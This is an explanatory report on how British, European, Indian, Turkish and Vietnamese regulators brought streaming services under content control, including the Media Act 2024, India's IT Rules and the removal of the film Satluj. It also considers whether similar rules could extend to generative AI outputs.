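# How film and broadcast regulators extended their authority to streaming, and what that suggests for AI outputs

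## What film and broadcast regulators control, and on what legal basis

Most countries have a content regulator, a public body with legal power over what films, programmes or online material may show. It may be a film board, a broadcasting authority or a communications regulator such as Britain's Ofcom, which covers television and much of the internet. Content regulators grew up around cinemas and television channels in the twentieth century, and both were easy to find because cinemas had fixed premises and channels needed transmitters. When streaming services began sending films and series over the internet, much of what they showed fell outside the old rules for some years. Many governments have since brought it back under official control through new statutes, executive rules or orders to remove particular titles. This return of control is called reassertion here.

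The same regulators now face generative models, AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. An AI output is whatever such a model produces for a user. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that eight in ten British children and two thirds of adults already use these models. Whether the regulators' authority will extend to AI outputs depends a good deal on its legal basis, and that authority has always had more than one.

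### Film: approval before showing

British film control began as a fire regulation. In April 1909 Herbert Samuel, a junior Home Office minister, asked the House of Commons to pass a small bill to address the danger from the highly inflammable film then used in projectors. He wanted the Home Office to make safety regulations and local councils to license the premises (Hansard, 1909). One member, Watson Rutherford, feared that the Home Office would make the regulations so strict that shows would become practically impossible. Neither man mentioned the content of the films.

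The bill became the Cinematograph Act 1909, and councils soon used it to control what went on inside the buildings they licensed, because they could set their own licence conditions. Terra Media's *Cinema and film laws*, a reference guide to media statutes, explains that this let them use a fire law for moral purposes and adopt the classifications of the British Board of Film Censors. An early case, described in EBSCO's *Cinematograph Act*, was the London County Council's ban on a film of the African American boxer Jack Johnson. The Board had no statutory power, so its decisions bound a cinema only when a council made them a condition of the cinema's licence. In 1952 a second British Act extended licensing to non-flammable film and, as Terra Media records, required councils to restrict the screening of works unsuitable for children.

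India's own Cinematograph Act, also of 1952, regulates content openly. India Code's *The Cinematograph Act, 1952* (1952), as it stood in January 2026, requires anyone who wants to exhibit a film to apply first to the Board of Film Certification, whose members the central government appoints. The Board may pass the film for everyone, with or without an age marker to guide parents, or only for adults, or only for a particular profession or class of persons. It may order cuts. It may also refuse a certificate, and must do so if it considers that any part of the film would, for instance, harm national security or relations with other countries, offend against decency, defame someone or be likely to incite a crime. The applicant can appeal to a High Court. A person who shows an uncertified film risks up to three years in prison, a fine of up to a million rupees, or both. The holder of a certificate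 cannot be punished under obscenity law for what the certified film contains.

Under prior certification, nobody may show a work until an official body has approved or rated it. This is workable for film because each film is finished before the public sees it and there are few enough for a committee to watch.

### Broadcasting: a licence and a code

Broadcast regulators mostly judge programmes after they air, because they cannot review a live news bulletin in advance. Their authority over broadcasters comes from the licence. In Britain, *Part I Independent Television Services* of the Broadcasting Act 1990 makes it an offence to provide a regulated television service without a licence. The *Communications Act 2003* requires every such licence to include conditions that bind the holder to Ofcom's standards code.

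A standards code is a set of rules on harm, offence, accuracy or impartiality that a service must follow and that the regulator enforces after publication. Section 319 of the *Communications Act 2003* lists the aims of the British code. Ofcom must protect people under eighteen, keep out material likely to incite crime, secure due accuracy and due impartiality in news, and protect the public from offensive and harmful material. When setting the rules, it must consider, among other things, the likely size and composition of the audience, its expectations, and the chance that someone will come across a programme by accident. When a broadcaster breaks the code, Ofcom normally publishes a finding explaining why. It reserves statutory sanctions for breaches that are deliberate, serious, repeated or reckless, according to its *The legislative background* (2021).

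Other governments have combined the two models in different ways. The United States leaves much less room for either because its constitution strongly protects speech.

### Where the legal power comes from

Each model rests on a basis of jurisdiction, the fact that gives a regulator legal power over a service. Five such bases matter here, and the internet has weakened some of them much more than others.

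The 1909 Act regulates film exhibition by controlling premises. This approach fails almost completely online, because a person who watches a film on a laptop at home enters no licensed building. The Indian Act seems better suited to home viewing, since it defines a "place" to include houses, tents and vehicles. But it penalises whoever exhibits the film there, and it is far from clear who that is when a viewer presses play in a living room.

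Television gave the state a different basis for control. Radio frequencies are scarce, so governments allot them and can attach conditions. Ofcom's *Apply for a TV broadcast licence* (2022) lists two licences that a company needs to broadcast television for a single event in Britain, one under the Wireless Telegraphy Act for the transmission and one under the Broadcasting Act for the service. Video over the internet doesn't need its own frequency, so it doesn't need the transmission licence. Britain kept the service licence, which a scheduled channel needs even if it goes out only over the internet. That licence suits channels, though, not catalogues from which viewers pick what they like.

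A regulator can also have authority over a service because its provider is based in the country. Under *Part 4A On-Demand Programme Services* of the Communications Act 2003, the basic British definition covers an on-demand service only if the provider has its head office in the United Kingdom and takes its editorial decisions there. European Union law applies this basis generally through the country-of-origin principle, under which the state where a service is established regulates it, even when the audience is elsewhere. This basis still works for domestic companies on the internet, but it is nearly useless against foreign ones, which can now serve a country without opening an office there. It also encourages jurisdictional arbitrage, in which companies choose a location or legal form to come under weaker rules.

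Under a targeting test, a regulator has power over any service that aims at an audience in its country, wherever the company is established. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the main British law on social media and search engines, goes a little further. According to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*, the Act covers services with "links with the UK" wherever the company is based, and a significant number of British users is enough to make such a link. On the internet, however, a regulator can have legal authority over a company without the means to enforce it, because a company with no staff, assets or licence in the country may refuse to pay a fine. The law lecturer Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) notes in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that the message board 4chan rejects Ofcom's jurisdiction over internet services in the United States.

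If a government can't reach the speaker, it can order an intermediary, a company between speaker and audience such as an internet provider, app store or platform, to block or remove content. In a narrow recent example, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows an authorised officer who is satisfied that a platform or search service carries unlawful weapons content to give its provider a removal notice. Power over intermediaries is the one legal basis that grew stronger online, because so much material passes through so few companies. But an official has to find the item first, and it has to stay in one place long enough for a company to remove it. An order to an internet provider will also often block a whole site because of one film.

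### A programme, a post and an AI output

These powers apply to different things in law, and a streaming service is the simplest of them. Part 4A describes a service whose principal purpose is to provide programmes to the public, at a time the viewer chooses, from a range that the provider has selected. Someone must have editorial responsibility for the service, which means general control over which programmes are in the range and how the provider organises them, but not necessarily over the content of any single programme. A streaming company is therefore answerable for a film it did not help make, because it put the film in the catalogue. Who holds this control can be disputed. *Regulator Clarifies Meaning of Editorial Responsibility for On-Demand Programme Services* (Prosser, 2012) describes a case in which Ofcom asked the body then supervising on-demand services to reconsider. A provider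 needs no licence, but it must notify the regulator before it starts, as Ofcom's *Video on-demand* states. The largest services, including Netflix, now face stricter British rules under the government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 video on demand VoD services*.

A user's post has no editor in this sense. According to a Council of Europe paper on European law, the provider of a catalogue is responsible for everything in it, including other people's work, while a host is exempt from liability and must act only when someone asks. Some services involve both roles. In 2017, Ofcom found that a music company's YouTube channel was itself an on-demand programme service, with the company as its responsible editor, although YouTube hosted the videos (Simkins, *When is a YouTube Channel an on-demand programme service*, 2017). Hosts have more duties under newer law than under the old exemption.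 *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, summarises the British duty as one to run systems and processes that protect users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content. This duty still concerns how the service is run, and no one has to approve each post.

An AI output fits neither description. A generative model has no catalogue, and users can request anything they can describe. Nobody at the company picks the output, and no film board or editor can review it beforehand, because the model produces it on request and delivers it immediately. Usually only one person sees it. Still, the company is more than a host. Rei-Anderson points out that a chatbot provider can steer the model with hidden instructions and automatically moderate requests and responses. But these controls apply to the whole system, whereas a film board decides about one work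 at a time.

The legal status of an AI output can change with how it is used. If a user posts an AI-generated picture on a social network, British law treats it as that user's post, just as if a person had drawn it, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* traces this rule to a clause on content that a user makes with an automated tool, and argues that the user need only apply the tool, not control it. If a streaming company adds an AI-generated film to its catalogue, the film should count as a programme like any other, because editorial responsibility depends on selecting the work, not on how it was made.

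Existing rules are hard to apply to AI output that stays in a private conversation. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks with only one user, does not search the internet and does not let users share its answers with each other on the service, unless it can generate pornographic content. Even when a chatbot is part of a service that the Act covers, it is doubtful that the Act covers the private exchange. In 2024 Ofcom told companies that anything a user-made chatbot produces is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson questions that reading because the Act's duties on illegal content apply only to material that another user may encounter. Rei-Anderson's view seems to fit the Act's wording better. The Act's risk assessments also depend on how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, and a private answer does not spread. The broadcasting rules would be no easier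 to apply. They require Ofcom to consider the size of a programme's audience and whether people might come across it by chance. A private answer has an audience of one person, who asked a question but may not have expected the answer.

### Whether control will extend to AI outputs

Official control returned over streaming, and Britain has prepared one route by which it could extend to AI outputs. Under section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, ministers may amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to place its duties on any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content. They may include services abroad that have links with the United Kingdom. The power concerns illegal content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain serious offences, so it would not extend rules like the broadcasting code's on offence or impartiality to AI. It also imposes no duty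 by itself. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it groundwork. On 8 December 2026 the British government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. Its announcement, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), acknowledges that regulators find harm harder to detect in chatbot conversations, which are private, involve one person and often last for hours.

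Opinion on how to regulate AI outputs falls roughly into three camps. Some expect AI outputs to come under existing content law much as streaming did, because the regulators, duties and fines already exist and legislators need only widen the definitions. Others think AI outputs need their own rules, because existing law covers works published to an audience, and a private answer to a request is different. A third group would give content regulators no authority over AI outputs, arguing that control over a model's answers would also give regulators power over what people may ask, read and write.

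Part of this disagreement is about principle, but much of it depends on facts that the history of streaming can help establish. An AI company may be able to escape a regulator by staying abroad. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that others can run and alter it on their own machines, may leave no company to regulate. Rule lag, the time between a new channel's arrival and the first binding content rules that cover it, may be so long that the rules describe a product people no longer use. Countries may also want incompatible things, and companies would then have to adapt a service or model to each country's language, law or norms, which is called localisation. The United States has a version of this problem internally, since states pass their own laws and federal law can displace them (preemption).

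## How streaming escaped and came back under regulation in Britain and the European Union

Streaming escaped British content rules mainly because the largest companies had their offices outside Britain. This was possible under a European Union rule written for satellite and cable television more than twenty years before Netflix arrived in Britain.

### The European bargain over television

During the 1980s satellites and cables began to carry channels across European borders, and a channel that reached several countries risked having to satisfy several national codes. The Television without Frontiers Directive of 1989, which each member state had to write into its own law, set common minimum rules on matters such as advertising, incitement to hatred and the protection of children. Each state enforced those rules on the broadcasters established there, and every other state had to let their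 programmes in. Under this country-of-origin principle a government gives up most of its power over foreign channels and relies on foreign regulators. It can still suspend a foreign channel temporarily, but only after repeated and serious breaches of the rules on children or hatred.

The bargain works only if everyone agrees which state is the home state. A 1997 amendment decided this mainly by where the broadcaster has its head office and where it makes decisions about its schedule. If these are in different states, the home state depends on where its staff work. A company can therefore change its home state by moving, and governments had already gone to court over broadcasters that they accused of moving to avoid national rules.

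In 2007 the EU extended the directive to on-demand services and renamed it the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. On-demand services got lighter rules than television. The directive's preamble justifies this on the grounds that on-demand viewers have more choice and control, and that the services affect society differently. For example, television channels could not show anything that might seriously impair a child's development, but an on-demand service could offer the same material if children would not normally see or hear it.

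### Britain's narrow rules and the Netflix gap

Britain put the 2007 amendment into effect on 19 December 2009 by adding Part 4A to the *Communications Act 2003*. Part 4A originally had only two general rules on programme content. Services could not carry material likely to incite hatred based on race, sex, religion or nationality, and they had to keep seriously harmful material away from under-18s. Most of the other duties concerned advertising, sponsorship and product placement. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code for television and radio also covers accuracy, impartiality, offence, unfair treatment and privacy, but Part 4A had no rules on these. In *The Media Act* (2026), Ofcom describes the rules it has enforced on British on-demand services since 2010 as narrower than the code.

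Part 4A applied only to providers under British jurisdiction as the directive defined it. Netflix opened in Britain in 2012 but ran its European business from Luxembourg and later the Netherlands, so Ofcom had no power over it, even though it met every other condition in Part 4A. The directive was designed to work this way, and while Britain belonged to the EU it could not have imposed its own content code on Netflix without breaking the directive. Netflix still had to meet the directive's minimum rules, under the regulator of its home state.

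When Britain left the single market at the end of 2020, it also left the system under which another state's regulator answered for a service based there. Ministers replaced the reference to European jurisdiction in the *Communications Act 2003* with the present two-part test, based on head office and editorial decisions. A service that failed either part stayed outside British regulation, so British viewers lost the foreign safeguard and no domestic one replaced it. Leaving this gap open was now a domestic choice, because European law no longer stopped Parliament from closing it.

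### What the Media Act 2024 changed

Parliament closed most of the gap with the Media Act, which became law on 24 May 2024. The *Media Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, 2024) trace the Act to a review of public service broadcasting that the government announced in November 2020 and a white paper of April 2022. Much of the Act helps traditional broadcasters compete, but Part 4 changed which on-demand services Ofcom can regulate and what it can require of them.

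The Act created a category called the "non-UK on-demand programme service". Such a service meets the British definition in every respect except location, and the provider makes it available for people who include members of the public in the United Kingdom. Jurisdiction over these services therefore depends on their audience. Ofcom's *Stronger protections for UK audiences under new content and accessibility standards* (2026) refers to services that "target and profit from UK audiences". The statutory wording looks somewhat wider than a strict targeting test, because it depends only on whom the service is for, not on marketing or local prices.

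A foreign service takes on the new content duties only if it is also a "Tier 1" service, meaning it fits a description that ministers set in regulations. Oddly, a small British service with 100,000 users must follow the older on-demand rules, while a foreign one of the same size need not.

Ministers had to obtain a report on the market from Ofcom before they could set the description. They asked for it in September 2024 and received it in May 2025, according to the government's *Statement on designation of Tier 1 video on demand VoD services*. The report remains unpublished because it contains confidential commercial information, so it is hard for outsiders to judge the threshold ministers chose. Ministers considered basing the threshold on turnover, catalogue size or spending on content, but settled on the number of users.

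The draft text, DCMS's *The On-demand Programme Services (Tier 1 Services) Regulations 2026* (2026), sets the Tier 1 threshold at an average of more than 500,000 users a month in the United Kingdom, normally over the previous twelve months. A user is anyone in the country who selects and watches a programme on the service, whether or not they pay. Osborne Clarke's *UK Media Act* (2026), written after the regulations took effect, gives the same figure. UK Parliament's *On-demand Programme Services (Tier 1 Services) Regulations 2026* (2026) lists them under the "made negative" procedure, in which regulations stand unless either House votes them down. They came into force on 1 April 2026, and qualifying providers have had to notify Ofcom since then, as Wiggin's *Two significant Ofcom consultation documents published* notes.

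The government expects the threshold to catch more than twenty services, including Netflix, Amazon Prime Video, Disney+, ITVX and Channel 4. Another law firm, CMS, found this surprising, and its *All things VoD Code* reports that its own media team struggled to name twenty. The firm also notes that a service close to the line may be unsure of its status because the regulations describe the services they cover without naming them.

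The regulations leave out two large sources of viewing. BBC iPlayer stays under the Broadcasting Code for now, and the government intends to move it to the new code later. Viewing through a video-sharing platform such as YouTube does not count towards the threshold unless the channel belongs to one of the commercial public service broadcasters. The government considers full Tier 1 duties disproportionate for these channels because many are small and their audiences can swing sharply from month to month. That is reasonable for a hobbyist, but it also means that a company could reach millions of British viewers through its YouTube channel without becoming a Tier 1 service.

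### Which broadcasting rules Ofcom copied and which it changed

On 14 May 2026 Ofcom published two drafts, a Standards Code on the content of programmes and an Accessibility Code on subtitles and similar aids. The Standards Code closely follows the Broadcasting Code, including its section numbering, according to CMS's *Media Act 2024*. Parliament had left Ofcom little room to depart from that code, because the objectives in *Standards code for Tier 1 services*, a section of the amended Communications Act, largely repeat those for television.

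Parliament changed what Ofcom must weigh when it writes the rules. The list of factors for large streaming services, in *Tier 1 standards code*, omits the television test of accidental viewing. It includes a programme's age, how long it stays on the service, whether people have to pay, and how far information about it lets them decide whether to watch.

The rules for streaming differ most clearly from those for television on timing. British television keeps material unsuitable for children off the air before nine in the evening, a rule known as the watershed. Ofcom dropped this rule for streaming because viewers can watch at any hour. Streaming services must protect children by other means, such as age ratings, PIN codes and parental controls, and Ofcom does not prescribe a particular system. They may show offensive material if the context justifies it, but Ofcom gives more weight than it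 does for television to whether viewers are told in advance what a programme contains.

The rules requiring due accuracy and due impartiality in news carry over almost unchanged. A Tier 1 provider must also keep its own opinions on political controversies out of its programmes, except on the provision of on-demand services. For other programmes about politics, Ofcom proposes to let a service achieve balance across several titles if it tells viewers they are linked, which is one of the more contested parts of the draft. CCIA's *Consultation response form* (2026), from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objects that a broadcaster controls what people see and in what order, whereas an on-demand viewer may never open the second programme. It adds that services would have to map their catalogues by topic and viewpoint, and keep linked titles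 available together even when their licences expire at different times. CCIA wants the impartiality rules confined to news, giving American late-night satire as an example of what they could otherwise cover. The rules may have little practical effect at first, since CMS notes that Ofcom found Tier 1 services carry little news.

Some smaller changes suit a permanent international library. According to the questions in its blank *Consultation response form*, Ofcom proposes to let services keep archive programmes up during elections and to define crime by British law. The draft is stricter on suicide and would require "exceptional editorial justification" for explicit detail about novel or unusual methods. Ofcom cites the risk of having such scenes available at any time, and viewers can also search for them and replay them.

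Ofcom kept the same level of protection for people who appear in programmes, including licensed titles, and may suffer unfair treatment or an invasion of privacy. Broadcasters already work under that principle, but CCIA argues that they make or commission more of what they show. A streaming service might license a twenty-year-old documentary whose producer has gone out of business, and then be unable to find out whether the participants consented. CCIA asks Ofcom to require only reasonable checks on licensed titles. The draft has no sections on sponsorship or product placement because the older on-demand rules, which Tier 1 services must also follow, already cover them.

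The Accessibility Code sets quotas as a share of a service's whole catalogue. The Media Act fixed the targets for the second and fourth years, and Ofcom proposes interim targets for the first and third. The first year begins when Ofcom publishes the final code, or when a service enters Tier 1 if that is later.

| Anniversary | Subtitles | Audio description | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
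| Second | 40% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Third | 60% | 7.5% | 4% |
| Fourth onwards | 80% | 10% | 5% |

Audio description is a spoken account of what is happening on screen. Television rules let broadcasters leave certain genres out when calculating how much of it they must provide. Ofcom proposes no such exclusions for streaming, which could make the requirement harder to meet for services that show a lot of live sport. A provider can apply for an exemption on grounds such as cost or technical difficulty.

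### When the codes bind, and how viewers can complain

Both texts of May 2026 are drafts. Consultation on them closed on 7 August 2026, and Ofcom planned to publish final versions before the end of the year. Under the *Communications Act 2003*, a Tier 1 service must comply with the Standards Code only from twelve months after the first code is published or the service enters Tier 1, whichever is later. Ministers can shorten this period for a service they name, but the draft regulations name none. The Standards Code therefore cannot bind Netflix before August 2027, and if Ofcom keeps to its timetable, it will do so in late 2027.

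Until then a British viewer with a complaint about a foreign service has, in the government's words, "limited recourse". The new code should change this, but Ofcom has yet to decide how it will handle complaints and investigations, and said it would consult formally on both once the final codes were out. One idea is a quicker procedure for failures such as a missing warning, with the full broadcasting procedure used for serious or repeated breaches. The quicker procedure would not cover complaints about fairness and privacy, because Ofcom's statutory role there is different. CCIA wants Ofcom to accept complaints only from viewers in Britain, so that people elsewhere cannot use the process to challenge programmes made in their own countries. It also asks Ofcom not to treat scattered complaints about a very large catalogue as proof of a systemic failure. The maximum fine for each breach is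 £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, and a company that earns a lot from British subscribers has good reason to pay it.

### The European Union kept the home state in charge

The EU also narrowed the difference between television and streaming when it revised its own directive in 2018. On-demand services and channels now follow the same basic rule on protecting children, and on-demand catalogues must contain at least 30% European works. The revision also covered video-sharing platforms for the first time. As under Britain's Online Safety Act, a platform's duties concern its systems. It must take appropriate measures, such as reporting tools, age checks and parental controls, to protect children from harmful videos and the general public from incitement to violence or hatred and from certain criminal content.

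The EU kept the country-of-origin principle and applied it to platforms too, so one member state is responsible for each platform. A platform based outside the EU still falls under a member state's jurisdiction if its parent company or a subsidiary is established there. The main exception allows a state that requires its own services to help fund European productions to require the same of services that target its audience from another member state, but only in proportion to their revenue there. France used this exception in a 2021 decree that requires large foreign streaming services to invest at least a fifth of their French revenue in French and other European productions.

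There is no comparable exception for what programmes contain. A state may restrict a foreign on-demand service temporarily, but only for grave breaches, such as incitement to hatred, and under a procedure that the European Commission supervises. With the Commission's prior agreement, it may also act against a provider that settled in another state to escape stricter rules. Otherwise the Dutch regulator judges what Netflix shows to viewers in Paris or Warsaw. A targeting test like Britain's would expose a service to as many as 27 national codes, the problem the 1989 bargain was meant to solve.

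The 2018 text requires the Commission to evaluate the directive by 19 December 2026 and to propose changes where appropriate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to any proposal. The last revision took from May 2016 to November 2018 to pass, and states then had until September 2020 to write it into national law. The present division of power will therefore last for some time, whatever the Commission recommends.

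### Should streaming and television have the same rules?

Ofcom and the British government defend the Media Act mainly on grounds of consistency. They argue that people watch the same kinds of drama and documentary on the same screen, and that a harmful scene is just as harmful when it is streamed. Audience figures partly support this argument. According to the government's statement, 85% of adults in Britain use an on-demand service every month and 67% watch live television. Roseveare (2026), in *Ofcom*, a trade-press report on the regulator's annual study, adds that 26% of people turn first to Netflix when they want something to watch, against 25% for the BBC. When audiences are this similar, it is difficult to defend strict rules for broadcasters and hardly any for their largest rivals.

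These figures cover only the audience. Whether the harm is also the same depends on how people come to see a programme, and the streamers have a real argument that it is not. The explanatory notes to the Media Act describe broadcasting as something "pushed" at viewers and on-demand programmes as something they "pull" from a catalogue. People who have read a title, a summary and an age rating before pressing play are less likely to be surprised by what they see. The streamers can also point to Ofcom's November 2025 review, which found that age ratings, warnings and parental controls were broadly adequate. But that review assessed services already under Ofcom's rules, not the foreign ones that had been outside them. It also found that parental controls work inconsistently across devices and that services could tell people more about the tools available.

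The argument from viewer choice works best against rules on offence, because a clear warning lets people avoid what would upset them, and the draft code largely reflects this. It does little against rules on accuracy, since viewers can't learn from a label that a documentary is wrong. It does nothing for a person whom a film treats unfairly or whose privacy it invades, because the harm comes from other people watching. CCIA's point about old licensed titles is a better argument against those rules, though it is a stronger reason for a lighter duty to investigate than for having no rule.

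Some critics accept that streaming and television should face equal rules, but would rather relax the broadcasting rules than tighten those for streaming. According to CMS, they complain that Ofcom is raising streaming to the level of television when the same connected sets also carry material that is regulated much less. The exemption for channels on video-sharing platforms strengthens their case, since Netflix will soon face an impartiality rule that a popular political channel on YouTube does not. Ofcom has begun a wider review of broadcasting regulation, but large streaming services will have to check their catalogues against the new code in the meantime.

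## Removal orders and self-censorship in India, Turkey and Vietnam

Governments in India, Turkey and Vietnam already order streaming services to take down particular titles, while the content code Britain has legislated for foreign services will not bind them until August 2027 at the earliest. In each of the three countries, a ministry or broadcasting council handles most of these orders and usually explains little in public. Published orders account for only part of what is missing from streaming there, because services also drop films they expect to cause trouble.

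### India's code of ethics

India's film board, the CBFC, certifies films for cinemas but not for streaming services, which Indians usually call OTT ("over the top"). Film Information's *OTT Platforms Still Outside CBFC Ambit* (2025) reports that L. Murugan, a junior information minister, told the lower house of Parliament on 17 December 2025 that the board has no role in streaming. Streaming services instead fall under Part III of the IT Rules 2021.

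The government issued these rules in February 2021 under the Information Technology Act 2000, so Parliament did not have to pass a new statute. Human Rights Watch (2026) objects that the Act did not cover streaming sites or digital news. The rules impose a Code of Ethics that requires services to take care with, for example, material that could affect India's sovereignty, security, foreign relations or public order. In December 2023 a member of the upper house asked whether the government planned to certify streaming content. In its written reply, *Regulation of Content on OTT Platforms* (2023), the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting pointed to the code, under which services sort their own titles into five age categories.

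Complaints pass through three tiers. The first is the service itself, which has fifteen days to respond. An unsatisfied viewer can then go to a self-regulating body that the industry sets up under a retired senior judge or another independent figure. The third tier is the ministry, where a committee of officials from several departments can recommend a warning, an apology, a new age rating, cuts or removal. Separately from the complaints process, the ministry's top official can order an immediate block in an emergency without hearing the service first.

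This is lighter than prior certification, since a service can release a film without waiting for approval. But the service loses some protection, because a cinema certificate shields its holder from prosecution for obscenity and a self-assigned rating does not. The state can also act against a streamed film at any time after its release.

Indian courts have suspended parts of the system. Human Rights Watch lists stays on the code's requirements for digital news media and on the three-tier complaints mechanism, and notes the Madras High Court's concern that government oversight might rob the media of its independence. Those disputes were about news, though, and the government told Parliament in December 2025 that the three tiers govern streaming.

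The ministry can also act against a whole service. In July 2025 it ordered internet providers to block 25 streaming services, including Ullu and ALTT, over material it considered obscene, and it blocked a smaller group in 2026. Most of these were small services known for erotic drama. Such an order goes much further than the code, because it blocks every title in the catalogue, including those that nobody complained about.

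The government can change the system quickly because it rests on executive rules. Human Rights Watch describes a 2023 amendment that created an official fact-checking body, which the Supreme Court put on hold the next year, and an October 2025 amendment that formalised a central portal through which many agencies can send takedown notices to platforms. A February 2026 amendment set rules for synthetic content and cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful material from 36 hours to three.

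A further draft, open for comment until 29 April 2026, would require ordinary users who comment on news and current affairs to follow the code of ethics, as registered publishers do. It would also let the committee of officials review whatever the ministry referred to it. The government says it needs the changes to fight misinformation and deepfakes. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Proposed Indian IT Rules grant government powers to censor independent journalists* (2026) argues that regulating a lone reporter like a large media company will silence critical reporting. The objection has force even if the code suits Netflix, because a large company can appoint a complaints officer and pay lawyers to contest an order, while someone with a YouTube channel usually can't.

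### Satluj

The film *Satluj* went through almost every part of this system. It is about Jaswant Singh Khalra, a bank employee in Amritsar who used municipal and crematorium records to document killings by the Punjab police during the campaign against Sikh separatists. Khalra listed about 2,000 victims in one district and thought the total for the state could reach 25,000. A lawyer who has represented victims' families told NPR that the larger number is probably an exaggeration (*How India's blocking of a film exposing real-life police abuses backfired*, 2026). Khalra disappeared in 1995, and a court later convicted six police officers of abducting and murdering him.

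The filmmakers finished the film in 2022 and applied for a cinema certificate. The News Minute's *Why Diljit Dosanjh's Satluj was removed from OTT two days after release* gives their account of what followed. The board first made them drop the title *Ghallughara*, a Punjabi word associated with massacres of Sikhs, and they chose *Punjab '95*. It then suggested 21 cuts, and the list grew to 127. The director, Honey Trehan, says the board wanted to remove references to Khalra, to Punjab and to Indira Gandhi, the prime minister assassinated by her Sikh bodyguards in 1984. Trehan recalls that when he argued that the film drew on news reports and court testimony, a board official answered, "Who speaks the truth so loudly in today's times?" The filmmakers went to the Bombay High Court, withdrew the case and accepted some of the changes, but Trehan says the list kept growing. They pulled the film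 from its premiere at the Toronto festival in 2023.

The filmmakers then gave up on cinemas. On Friday 3 July 2026 the Indian streaming service ZEE5 released the film uncut under a third title, *Satluj*. The filmmakers had avoided publicity because they feared it would stop the release. ZEE5 at first resisted calls to withdraw the film, saying it would do so only after a formal communication from the government. One arrived on Sunday, and by that evening the film had disappeared, in some cases while viewers were watching it. ZEE5 said it would be unavailable "in India until further notice".

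The government has not published its order, and officials have given two explanations. One official told the news agency ANI that *Satluj* lacked the certificate it needed for a theatrical release, and that the makers had changed its title and put it on a streaming service instead of making the cuts. Open Magazine's *‘Satluj Released Without Certification, Violated Norms,’ Says I&B Ministry* (2026) reports these remarks and adds that the official alleged a breach of the IT Rules without naming a provision. The complaint about the certificate seems legally weak, because less than seven months earlier the government had told Parliament that the board's certificates are for cinemas only, and *Satluj* never opened in one.

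The other explanation, from the news agency PTI, fits the law better. On this account, a film that goes straight to streaming needs no certificate, but the service must obey directions under the IT Rules, and the government gave one because of security concerns. ThePrint's *What's happening with Satluj* (2026), which relayed PTI's story, missed this distinction and stated that streaming content falls under the film board.

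The speed of the order suggests that the ministry used an emergency power, since the first tier alone allows fifteen days for a reply. ThePrint also cites a report that the government had set up a high-level committee from several departments to examine the film, so officials were apparently studying it after they had removed it.

Jagmohan Singh Raju, Punjab general secretary of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), made the best public case against *Satluj*. He told NPR that the authorities feared the film's portrayal of police violence could revive separatist feeling. He accepted that one film does not turn a crowd into separatists, but argued that it prepares people's minds for someone to exploit later. Separatist violence in Punjab killed many people within living memory, so the concern has some basis. But the same argument applies to almost any film about a grievance, including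 many that India has not restricted. The film's co-writer, Niren Bhatt, asked why *The Kashmir Files*, another film about violence in a troubled Indian state, could be released when *Satluj* could not. Because the order is secret, nobody outside the government can check whether it rests on a specific threat or only on Raju's general argument.

The order didn't stop people from seeing the film. Activists downloaded copies and shared them on WhatsApp and YouTube. Sikh groups showed them in temple courtyards and public streets across Punjab, and hundreds of people attended a screening in the village of Bandala one evening in July. ZEE5 asked people not to support piracy. In August, NPR found that the service had still not restored the film, and judged that the government's action had backfired. That is plausible, but it is hard to say whether the order increased the audience for *Satluj*, because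 its lead actor, Diljit Dosanjh, is one of India's biggest stars. The order did hurt ZEE5, which lost the use of a film whose rights it had bought, and other services now know the same may happen to them if they take on a similar film.

### Turkey's licence

Turkey put its existing broadcasting regulator in charge of streaming. The Radio and Television Supreme Council (RTÜK), whose nine members are elected by parliament, licenses and fines television and radio stations. Parliament extended the council's authority to the internet in 2018, and a regulation of August 2019 set out the details. Anyone who offers television or on-demand programmes over the internet to viewers in Turkey now needs a licence from the council. This includes foreign companies that target Turkish viewers, for example by broadcasting in Turkish or carrying advertisements for the Turkish market. If a service operates without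 a licence, the council can ask a judge to block it, and the judge must rule within 24 hours.

The regulation combines several bases of jurisdiction that Britain and the European Union keep apart. It uses a targeting test to determine which foreign services it covers. Those services must set up a company or branch in Turkey to hold the licence, which gives the council a local entity to fine. Both rules are backed by the power to have internet providers block the service. Britain's new rules for large foreign services don't require a local office.

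Netflix took out a licence and stayed. Its published lists of titles removed on government demand include none from Turkey before the regulation. The first Turkish removal came in April 2020, eight months after the regulation, when Netflix withdrew an episode of the American drama *Designated Survivor* that featured a fictional Turkish president. By the end of 2024 the council had secured the removal of six more titles or episodes, including the French film *Cuties*, the animated comedy *Sausage Party* and an episode of a *Jurassic World* cartoon for children. The timing doesn't prove that the licence caused the removals, since Netflix's Turkish audience was also growing, but the risk of losing the licence gave Netflix an obvious reason to comply.

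### Vietnam

Vietnam treats online films much more like films in cinemas. Under its Film Law of 2022, in force since January 2023, a company that puts films online must rate them by the official criteria and notify the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism of the titles and ratings before release. A company that cannot rate its own films must ask the authorities to do it. The ministry can also order a film's removal. A government decree that took effect at the same time extended television licensing to internet services, including foreign ones.

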